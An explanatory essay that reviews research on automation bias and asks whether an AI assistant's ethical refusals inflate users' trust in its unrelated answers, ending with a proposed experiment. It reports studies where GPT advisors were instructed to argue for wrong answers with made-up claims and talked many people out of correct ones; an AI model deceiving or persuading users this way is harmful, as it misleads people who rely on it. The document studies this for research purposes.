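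Some volunteers may also have thought that finding a meeting room and finding a fire exit were separate skills. If so, they did the opposite of overgeneralizing trust, because they didn't let a bad impression from one task affect their judgment of the next. But most of them recognised that the robot had made a mistake, and both tasks involved finding the way around the same building. A robot getting lost on the way to a room is better evidence of how it would guide people in a fire than an assistant's refusal to write an invoice is of how it would handle tax.

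Most participants in the smoke experiment gave reasons that had little to do with what they had seen. They said that the robot must know more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. One of the guests in Salem's house similarly trusted that someone had programmed the robot to do the right thing. This belief about the people behind the machine includes some moral trust, but the participants brought it with them instead of basing it on the robot's behaviour. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, also found that people more inclined to believe others are benevolent tended to trust a robot more in an emergency scenario.

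The owner may likewise have already assumed that a large company wouldn't sell an assistant that gives wrong tax dates. If so, she learned nothing new from the refusal and would have skipped the check even without it.

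## Automation bias and the lack of feedback

A volunteer who follows a robot down a smoky hallway soon sees whether it has led her to an exit. If the assistant gives the owner of the building firm the wrong tax date, she may not find out until a penalty notice arrives, and if it misses a deduction, she may never find out. Until she finds out, nothing corrects her trust in the assistant, whatever first caused it.

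Automation bias makes this worse because a user who doesn't check an answer misses the evidence that checking would have given her. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and much of the recent evidence comes from studies of doctors.

### Errors of omission and commission

The aviation research distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the owner misses a payroll tax payment because the assistant left it off its list of the firm's deadlines. In an error of commission, someone follows the machine although other information contradicts it. The owner would make this error if she entered the assistant's date in her calendar while a letter from the tax office on her desk gave a different one.

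Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better.

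A related NASA report, *Automation*, compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid, and concluded that having the aid, not general inattention, caused the errors of omission. But the aid also modestly improved performance when it worked properly, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in 2010 as problems of attention. People have limited attention, and they can give less of it to a job that a machine seems to be handling. On this account, the owner could skip the check without believing anything in particular about the assistant, because she has wages to pay and a supplier on the phone, and the tax date looks finished. Her impression that the assistant is honest might still help her decide which jobs she can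 stop thinking about.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

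If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. It may have been larger among the doctors who read the recommendations, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. However, the comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap is help that the first group didn't get. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice would have.

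Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could separate the two in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, because their 46 dermatology doctors first answered each question alone. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

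In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one of the sources the AI cited supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The doctors judged for themselves which sources were supportive, so part of this difference may be because some wrong answers were more plausible than others.

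*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The ten correct suggestions may have made the later wrong ones more persuasive, but every radiologist saw them, so there is no comparison group. The radiologists might have deferred to the system from the first image.

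Sharing a machine's mistake isn't always the same as relying on the machine. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. But doctors who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because a misleading case can mislead people and machines alike. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. A researcher who had looked only at the assisted consultations might have blamed the assistant for all of the shared errors. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.)

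Studies of pathologists report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI output did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That rate is low mostly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. Among those, the rate was about 10%.

The balance was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong judgment to the AI's correct one 29 times. They switched from correct to wrong in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

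### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied both how often an AI advisor was right and whether people found out. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the last. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for and allowed made-up claims.

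A helpful advisor always argued for the right answer on the first four questions, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth question, all three advisors always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who then adopted the advisor's answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
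|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (students, conversations only) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (students, conversations only) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (online participants, AI advisor) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 (online participants, human advisor) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Rows from different experiments aren't directly comparable because the last question was chosen differently. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had been unsure about, and about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

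With feedback, participants learned to rely more on the more accurate advisor. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the inaccurate advisor was slightly more persuasive (48% against 38%), though that difference could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants with the unhelpful advisor reported more wrong advice than those with the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed the last piece of advice just as often. When feedback showed participants that an advisor was usually wrong, they couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they thought the unhelpful advisor was about equally likely to have made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have had instructions to mislead them (5.9). Someone who can't tell whether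 an AI is mistaken or deceptive will struggle to judge its competence and its honesty separately.

Knowing the subject helped only when people were sure of themselves. Across the experiments, participants who had been 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was true than when it was false. For those who had been 50% confident, the difference was about 1 percentage point. People often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, as the owner did with her tax return.

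### Whether a good record builds trust

Participants relied on the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human advisor. The figure for the AI was 90% after four confirmed successes, which was not a significant rise, and 55% after a mixed record. A good record seems mainly to have preserved participants' existing trust, while errors they knew about reduced it.

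That comparison slightly understates the effect of the good record, because the AI argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. In an unplanned analysis that corrected for this, Jones and colleagues found a rise from 74% to 90%. The third experiment had a similar result. When participants had seen the helpful advisor's four successes confirmed, 67% let it talk them out of a right answer, compared with 38% when they had the same advisor without confirmation. The feedback had also shown them that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which may have made them more willing to give way, but only 21% of participants with the unhelpful advisor gave way after learning the same thing about themselves.

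So a record of right answers can raise trust, but not by much in people who already trust an AI. If the owner began as trusting as these participants, the refused invoice can't have raised her reliance much. A refusal like that might matter more to a user who starts out sceptical, or to one who is deciding whether to forgive a mistake. Jones and colleagues tested records of accuracy. A single refusal is weaker evidence, so it should raise trust less than their helpful advisor's record did, if people weigh evidence sensibly.

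The owner could judge the refusal immediately because she knew the firm had never done the work, but she can't judge whether the tax date is correct. Someone in her position gets quick confirmation that an assistant behaves well but little or no confirmation that it knows its subject, so a belief in its competence that began with the refusal could last a long time.

These experiments probably overstate how easily people give way in ordinary use. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to defend a falsehood for five minutes. The feedback was unusually good because it came immediately and clearly stated which answer was right. In the multi-task experiment with the scripted assistant, people who got such feedback after every trial still revised their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed.

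*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors feedback that was harder to interpret. An AI had labelled each of 60 imaginary patients as highly or slightly sensitive to a new drug. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels made no difference to how well the drug worked, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet the 105 doctors treated 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

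Doctors who followed the labels saw results that seemed to confirm them. At those rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and do the same for untreated patients. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors in real clinics also have patients' histories to go on.

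### How often people visibly check

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs that users check a chatbot's answers. They studied two large collections of real conversations, which users had posted publicly or agreed to contribute to research. They used a language model to sort 368,644 user replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user disputed the answer or asked the chatbot to support or confirm it, and in the rest the user carried on.

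Checking was concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth had checking rates above 70%. Rates this high were more common in conversations that began with a request for technical help (14%) than in those that began with a request for writing (5%). Technical users may simply get better feedback, since they can soon see when code doesn't run.

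It is hard to say whether 28.7% overstates or understates how often people check. Anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted it. But the sample includes only answers that a user replied to, so it would leave out the owner, who wrote down the date and closed the window. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" also counts as a check, even though the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

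Users also had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported. When an answer mentions an official notice without linking to it, the user has to find it herself.

Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of disputes to acceptances was about twice as high after answers that contained a refusal as after other answers. This gives no sign that refusals in everyday use make people less critical of what chatbots say. But it isn't evidence against a halo effect either, because users may have been disputing the refusal itself, and the study didn't track how they responded to the chatbot on a new subject.

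### When it makes sense to rely on the machine

Leaving an answer unchecked can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking up the tax date would cost the owner $6 worth of her time and a late return would cost her $100. She should check if she thinks the chance of an error is above 6%. If she expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time, the check is well worth it. If the refusal has raised her estimate to 95%, skipping the check makes sense given what she believes, and her only mistake is the estimate. If the assistant really is right 95% of the time, she is correct to skip the check.

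The case for relying on AI is strong in some tasks. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard practice of two radiologists without AI, and false alarms were no more common. The trial tested the task radiologists would use such a system for, so a radiologist who trusts it more because of the trial is calibrating her trust. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them. The overall figures would not reveal this, because they combine the errors the AI prevented with any it caused.

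Doctors also lose accuracy by relying on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet having access to it apparently helped doctors little. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where the AI had the right one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counted 10 that described over-reliance or related biases, but also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after errors within the expected rate.

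A remedy for unchecked reliance can therefore do harm if it makes people suspicious of everything. It has to get them to reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

### What gets people to check, and at what cost

Prompt feedback did this in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but someone has to know the right answer to give it, and a user who knows the answer has less need of an assistant. The owner could get some feedback in a few minutes by asking about dates she already has from past returns. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, it has an 89% chance of making at least one mistake in ten such questions, but only a 67% chance in five. She would learn more about how well it handles tax than she did from the invoice, though a new or unusual filing may be harder for it than the old ones.

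Users can also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that wrong predictions from an AI sharply reduced people's accuracy at matching faces, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces such over-reliance. Deciding first doesn't eliminate the problem, since the dermatologists had done so and still gave up about a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted. It also takes effort on every question, including the many the AI gets right. It would do little for the owner, who doesn't know the date and could only guess.

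AI may help doctors about as much when they give their own diagnosis first as when they see the AI's opinion first. In a 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and doctors who saw it second both diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. This result doesn't measure how often either group accepted the AI's errors.

Telling people that a system makes mistakes can help, and the wording affects how much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images made up of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one kind of image. Participants who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of those images. Those who read that it was right 80% of the time, which is the same information, misclassified 20%, and those who read nothing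 misclassified 29%. The warnings did not appear to make participants do worse when the AI's advice was correct.

A vaguer warning helped the participants in Jones's experiments much less. The instructions said that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically, yet without feedback almost 90% adopted its last answer on questions they were unsure about. Warnings can also put people off good advice. The warning about ChatGPT's political bias, for example, made Americans less receptive to mainstream economics.

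An assistant could instead say when it is unsure of a particular answer, so that the user knows which answers to check. In the real conversations, the ratio of checks to acceptances was only about 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty. This may be partly because chatbots also hedge sound answers. If the assistant told the owner to confirm every date with the tax office, she would soon stop reading that advice. Such warnings are useful to her only if the assistant is wrong more often when it gives them.

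Users can check an AI's answer by reading the sources it cites, though this takes effort. In the dermatology study, when most of the doctors who rated the AI's citations found support for its answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. Checking the sources was therefore informative, but it also led doctors to accept many of the wrong answers, because a source can seem to support a false claim.

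Training has a mixed record. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong, though the study had no untrained group to show how they would have done without the training. In another flight-simulator experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Putting two people in the cockpit reduced neither kind of error. Looking up every date the assistant gives could help the owner catch a wrong deadline, but it wouldn't help her notice a return that the assistant never mentioned.

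## How to measure the effect

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that follows people from seeing an AI behave ethically to relying on its answers about something unrelated. Researchers have mostly tested the steps one at a time, though a few studies test two or three together.

### The nearest studies

The closest match comes from marketing. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, tested whether a company's gifts to charity make its products seem to work better. In four experiments, participants tried or inspected a wine, a hair-loss treatment, a teeth whitener or a program that sharpens images. Some had also read that the company gave money to a cause unrelated to the product. The maker of the teeth whitener, for instance, had supposedly donated to UNICEF, according to Kellogg Insight's *You Can Taste the Benevolence* (2015). Participants who knew about the giving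 rated the products' performance higher, even though they could judge that performance for themselves. Of 44 managers whom Chernev and Blair surveyed, 86% thought that a company's good deeds would not affect how well people think its products work.

The effect was stronger among people who considered themselves inexperienced wine drinkers. It was weaker when the company seemed to give out of self-interest, or when people learned of the gifts from its own advertising. If the same is true of AI assistants, the owner of the building firm should be quite susceptible, since she knows little about tax and saw the refusal herself.

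But the participants were rating products, and they didn't lose money if they overrated a wine. Chernev and Blair also cite research that points the other way. People expected companies that promote sustainability to make less powerful products, and they thought socially responsible firms were warmer but less competent. An experiment with AI should therefore be able to detect a fall in trust as well as a rise.

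Experiments have directly varied how ethically an AI teammate behaves. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, had 40 teams of two people and an AI complete three missions. The AI did something ethical or unethical in each mission, and the researchers measured trust in it and the team's performance. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports that an AI teammate's ethical violations affected people's trust in it, and that the kind of violation affected how ethical the AI seemed but not how much people trusted it. In both studies, people judged the AI in the same sort of work in which it had misbehaved, so neither study tested whether trust carries over to an unrelated task.

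A flight-simulator study by Parasuraman and Miller, summarised by Frazier and colleagues, is closer in design. The computer was either patient or prone to interrupting, and good manners could compensate for low reliability. However, the study varied manners rather than moral behaviour, and an assistant that commits fraud can still be patient.

Nahar and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's refusals affect how accurate its other answers seem, but the chatbot refused because it lacked knowledge, not on principle. Some users seem to judge a chatbot's quality by whether it refuses harmful requests. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people often look for obvious problems such as instructions for illegal acts, so a user might confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to make a bomb and still overlook its subtler biases.

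### An experiment that covers the whole chain

A full test would show people an assistant's conduct and then have them use the same assistant for something else. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to see ethical, neutral or unethical conduct, and to use an assistant that gets either 80% or 50% of the later questions right, making six groups. If every question has two options, 50% is the accuracy expected from guessing. Marks and colleagues used the same two accuracy levels but varied political agreement instead of conduct.

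The clips have to differ in morals and in as little else as possible. A plain refusal and a finished invoice would make a poor pair, because only the assistant that writes the invoice shows that it can write one. One solution is to have the assistant notice the same thing in every clip. A builder asks for an invoice for three jobs, and the assistant points out that, according to the firm's calendar, the third job hasn't happened. The clips then diverge:

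- **Neutral:** The builder says he forgot, and the assistant leaves the job off.
- **Ethical:** The builder says to bill for it anyway, and the assistant refuses because that would be fraud.
- **Unethical:** The builder says to bill for it anyway, and the assistant adds it.

The assistant's messages should be equally long and equally fluent in all three. Researchers can't use the normal check for equal skill, which is to have other people rate the clips. If the halo effect is real, raters will find the ethical assistant more skilful because it was ethical, and adjusting the clips until the ratings matched would remove the effect under study. It would be better to have raters judge only the part of the conversation before the builder replies, which is the same in every clip.

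Raters should also say how ethical each full clip seems, since people don't always admire a refusal. The experiment needs several stories of each kind. With only one story of each kind, an apparent effect of ethics might come from something particular to invoices.

After the clip, participants answer 20 factual questions on an unrelated subject with the assistant's help. They earn money for correct answers but don't learn which answers were right until the end, since the owner also had no feedback when she wrote down the tax date. Feedback would let participants learn the assistant's accuracy directly, and its effect is worth testing later.

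### Why there has to be a neutral group

Testing whether good conduct makes people too trusting requires a comparison with neutral conduct, not just unethical conduct. Suppose participants accept 60% of the assistant's wrong answers after seeing ethical conduct and 45% after seeing unethical conduct. If those who saw neutral conduct also accept 60%, ethical conduct had no effect, and the whole difference comes from people trusting the assistant less after seeing it act unethically. If they accept 45%, ethical conduct raised acceptance by 15 percentage points and unethical conduct had no effect.

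For someone deciding whether to give an AI prosocial drives, only the bonus, meaning the extra trust an AI gains by behaving well rather than neutrally, shows a downside of good conduct. The studies in which people rated a polite or rude robot, or read about a very moral or very immoral AI, can't separate this bonus from the penalty for bad conduct because they had no neutral group. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) describes a design with one robot that harms the team through poor performance, one that gains points at the team's expense, and one that does neither. After each round, players choose whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it. This design can measure the penalty for selfishness but not the bonus for good conduct, because no robot does more than its job.

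### The size of the effect

The quantity to estimate is the rise in reliance that good conduct causes, less whatever rise is justified:

> effect = (reliance after ethical conduct − reliance after neutral conduct) − change that the evidence warrants

The comparison has to be between groups whose assistants are equally accurate.

Researchers can make the warranted change in trust zero by telling participants that a computer flipped a coin to set the assistant's accuracy after the clip was made. The assistant's conduct in the clip then carries no information about its accuracy, so any difference in trust between the ethical and neutral groups is a mistake. But this announcement may make people think harder about the assistant than they usually would.

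Other participants should therefore hear nothing about the coin. They can reasonably apply what they know about real AI systems, so researchers need to estimate how much a refusal should raise a user's trust in the assistant's accuracy. In the invented tax example, reliable systems refuse 95% of the time and unreliable ones 90%. A user who thinks the assistant is equally likely to be right 80% or 50% of the time should raise her estimate of its accuracy from 65% to 65.4% after seeing it refuse. If the neutral group expects 66 right answers in 100 and the ethical group expects 71, the effect is the 5-point difference minus the justified 0.4 points, or 4.6 points.

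If the outcome is acceptance of wrong answers, the justified rise in belief has to be converted into a rise in acceptance. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a belief 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. At that rate, a justified rise of 0.4 points in belief would move acceptance from 50% to about 50.2%. This conversion is rough because letting an AI answer isn't quite the same as accepting its wrong answer, but it suggests that almost any detectable rise in acceptance would be excessive.

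The effect can be above zero even when people in the ethical group trust the assistant too little. People who expect 71 right answers from the 80% assistant underestimate it by 9 points, and the clip has made their estimate more accurate. People who expect 71 from the 50% assistant overestimate it by 21 points, 5 of which are due to the clip.

### What to record

Participants' beliefs and their behaviour can come apart, so the experiment should measure both. Park and colleagues cite research in which people accepted AI advice despite having reservations about the system. Four measures would cover most of what the owner might do:

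| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Estimate how many of the next 100 answers will be right | Being asked may make them more critical |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Answer, see the assistant's answer, and keep or change their own | The owner had no answer of her own |
| Paid checking | Decide whether to buy the correct answer | Prices are more explicit than in daily life |
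| Choice of advisor | Pick which of two assistants to consult | They may prefer the ethical one for its own sake |

The main measure should be how often participants accept wrong advice, because this is closest to the harm that overtrust causes. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy are the easiest measure to compare with the truth, and a small bonus for good estimates gives people a reason to be candid. Biswas and colleagues asked for this estimate after every trial, but here it would be safer to ask most participants only at the end, so that the question doesn't affect their behaviour.

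Researchers can set the price of a check so that buying it is worthwhile with one assistant but not the other. If a correct answer earns 50 cents and a check costs 15, a participant who knows nothing about the subject should buy the check when she thinks the assistant has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. On average, a check loses her 5 cents with the assistant that is right 80% of the time and gains her 10 cents with the one that is right 50% of the time. If people who saw ethical conduct check the 50% assistant less often, researchers can calculate how much money they lost as a result.

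Which advisor a person chooses is the weakest evidence of the four. Biswas and colleagues distinguish consulting an AI, where the user still makes the decision, from delegating to it, where she accepts its output. Someone might prefer to consult an honest assistant and still check everything it tells her.

Participants should also be able to answer "I don't know". If everyone has to pick an option, researchers can't distinguish people the assistant convinced from people who had no better idea. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice reduced how often people suspended judgment by about 16 percentage points and the share of questions they got right by about 18 points. Higher stakes didn't detectably change either result. The study also recorded how many of the six questions participants asked for advice on.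 This would be a useful measure to add, since people who think highly of an assistant may ask it more often.

### Accepting more advice or judging it better

If seeing an AI behave well makes people accept more of its wrong answers, it may also make them accept more of its right ones. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily she accepts answers in general.

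Suppose participants answer each question alone before they see the assistant's answer. When the two answers differ, participants who saw neutral conduct switch to the assistant's answer 80% of the time if it is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. For participants who saw ethical conduct, the rates are 86% and 60%. Signal detection theory assumes that each answer feels more or less convincing to the user, who accepts it if it feels convincing enough. Right answers tend to feel more convincing than wrong ones, but with a good deal of overlap.

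To recover these quantities, researchers convert each percentage into a z-score, its distance from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84 and 86% becomes 1.08. Then:

> sensitivity = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)
>
> criterion = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

Higher sensitivity means the user is better at telling right advice from wrong. A criterion below zero means she leans towards accepting advice, and one above zero means she leans towards rejecting it.

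| | After neutral conduct | After ethical conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 80% | 86% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | −0.67 |

Sensitivity barely changes, while the criterion falls by a quarter of a point. People accept more advice, both right and wrong, but are no better at telling which advice to accept. Simply subtracting one acceptance rate from the other would have misled the researchers. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 26, which looks like worse judgment, but mostly because the rate for right advice is closer to its ceiling and has less room to rise.

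A halo effect should produce this pattern, since believing that the assistant is generally competent doesn't help the user spot its mistakes. If sensitivity changed instead, the clip would have had a different effect, such as when a story about fraud makes people wary and they read more carefully.

Whether greater readiness to accept advice does harm depends on the assistant. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how often people end up right with an AI advisor, assuming that they never change an answer the AI agrees with. It adds up three cases: both are right; the user is right, the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer; or the user is wrong, the AI is right, and she switches. For a user who gets 60% of questions right alone and has the 80% assistant, the figure after neutral conduct is:

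> (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 79.6%

After ethical conduct, her accuracy with the accurate assistant rises to 80.3%. With the 50% assistant, the same change in readiness lowers her accuracy from 61.0% to 59.2%. The experiment should therefore vary the assistant's accuracy, because testing only the accurate assistant would suggest that good conduct helps people slightly, while testing only the inaccurate one would suggest that it slightly harms them.

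People may also start out too reluctant to take advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. The AI was right 77% of the time, so many of these people would have done better to accept its answer more often. The students in the experiments with a persuasive chatbot gave in to it far more often, so a display of good conduct would be more dangerous for them.

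Most participants will see little wrong advice. In 20 questions, someone who is right 60% of the time alone will have only two or three chances to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the assistant that is right 80% of the time. If she switches every time or never, the z-score of her switching rate is infinite. Researchers therefore have to fit one statistical model to everyone's answers, allowing for differences between people, instead of calculating each person's sensitivity and averaging.

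### How many people it would take

If each participant makes one judgment about wrong advice, an experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Three kinds of conduct and two levels of accuracy make six groups, so the experiment needs about 2,340 people to have the same chance at each level of accuracy.

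Asking each person for several judgments reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion to the number of judgments, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If each person makes six judgments and the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, about 160 people per group would be enough.

The real effect may be much smaller than 10 points. In the multi-task experiment, delegation differed by about two percentage points between the best and the worst previous task, even after people had watched the AI succeed or fail ten times. Seeing one refusal would probably have a smaller effect. Detecting a difference between 50% and 52% takes about 9,800 people per group if each person makes one judgment.

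| Acceptance of wrong advice | People per group, one judgment each |
|---|---|
| 50% against 60% | about 390 |
| 50% against 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% against 52% | about 9,800 |

If an experiment with 390 people per group finds no effect, a small effect could still exist. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter. A two-point rise would be unimportant for trivia, but it could add up for tax or medical questions if millions of people ask them.

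### Distance, selection and time

The same design can show how far trust spreads. After the invoice clip, participants could judge the assistant on tasks progressively further from what they saw:

- whether it would refuse another fraudulent request
- whether it would admit to not knowing something
- whether it has a tax deadline right
- whether it has a medical fact right
- whether a made-up shape belongs to a made-up category

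If users generalize sensibly, their trust should rise a lot for the tasks most related to the ones they saw, and the rise should shrink quickly towards zero as tasks become less related. If trust rises about equally for every task, people are probably applying one general impression to the assistant. Separate raters should judge how related the tasks seem, and researchers should also check how closely behaviour on those tasks is related across real assistants, because the two orderings may differ.

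To test whether people discount hand-picked examples, researchers could show everyone the same clip of an assistant behaving ethically and change only the explanation of how it was chosen. Some participants would read that a computer drew it at random from 20 tests, and others that someone picked it as the best of the 20. The best of 20 is almost no evidence of how the assistant usually behaves, so if both groups rely on the assistant equally, they have ignored how the clip was chosen.

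Chernev and Blair's finding about advertising suggests that people discount a company's own account of its good deeds. They may do so because the company looks selfish, without thinking about the examples it left out. If an independent laboratory picks the clip as the best of 20, people have no selfish motive to suspect, even though the other 19 clips are still left out.

Repeated sessions would show whether the effect lasts. Participants could use the same assistant once a week for a month, with examples of its good conduct shown only in the first session. Half of them would learn after each session which answers were right. The effect should fade in that half, and the speed would show how much direct experience it takes to correct a moral impression. In the other half it might not fade at all. Some people will drop out, and if those who distrust the assistant leave first, the remaining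 participants will look more trusting every week. Paying most of the fee at the end would help reduce dropout.

### What is wrong with trust questionnaires

It would be much easier to show people the clips and ask how competent and how honest the assistant seems, but answers to such questions tend to rise and fall together whatever the experimenter does.

Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their chatbot on 12 qualities, including "likable", "friendly", "competent", "intelligent" and "reliable", and to say whether they would use it again. A factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people answer alike, put all 13 items in one group. Their internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was .96 out of 1, which means that people gave nearly the same answer to "friendly" as to "competent". Researchers usually want high consistency, but a researcher who averages these items can't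 tell whether good conduct made the chatbot seem more skilful or just nicer.

Questionnaires with separate scales for competence and morals don't fully solve the problem. When Cheng and colleagues tested chatbots in live conversations, the approving one scored 0.30 points higher than the critical one on performance and 0.31 points higher on morals. Participants with a better opinion of AI in general also gave higher ratings on both. The simpler explanation is that a general good feeling raised both ratings, though the chatbot's approval may have been equally informative about its skill and its honesty.

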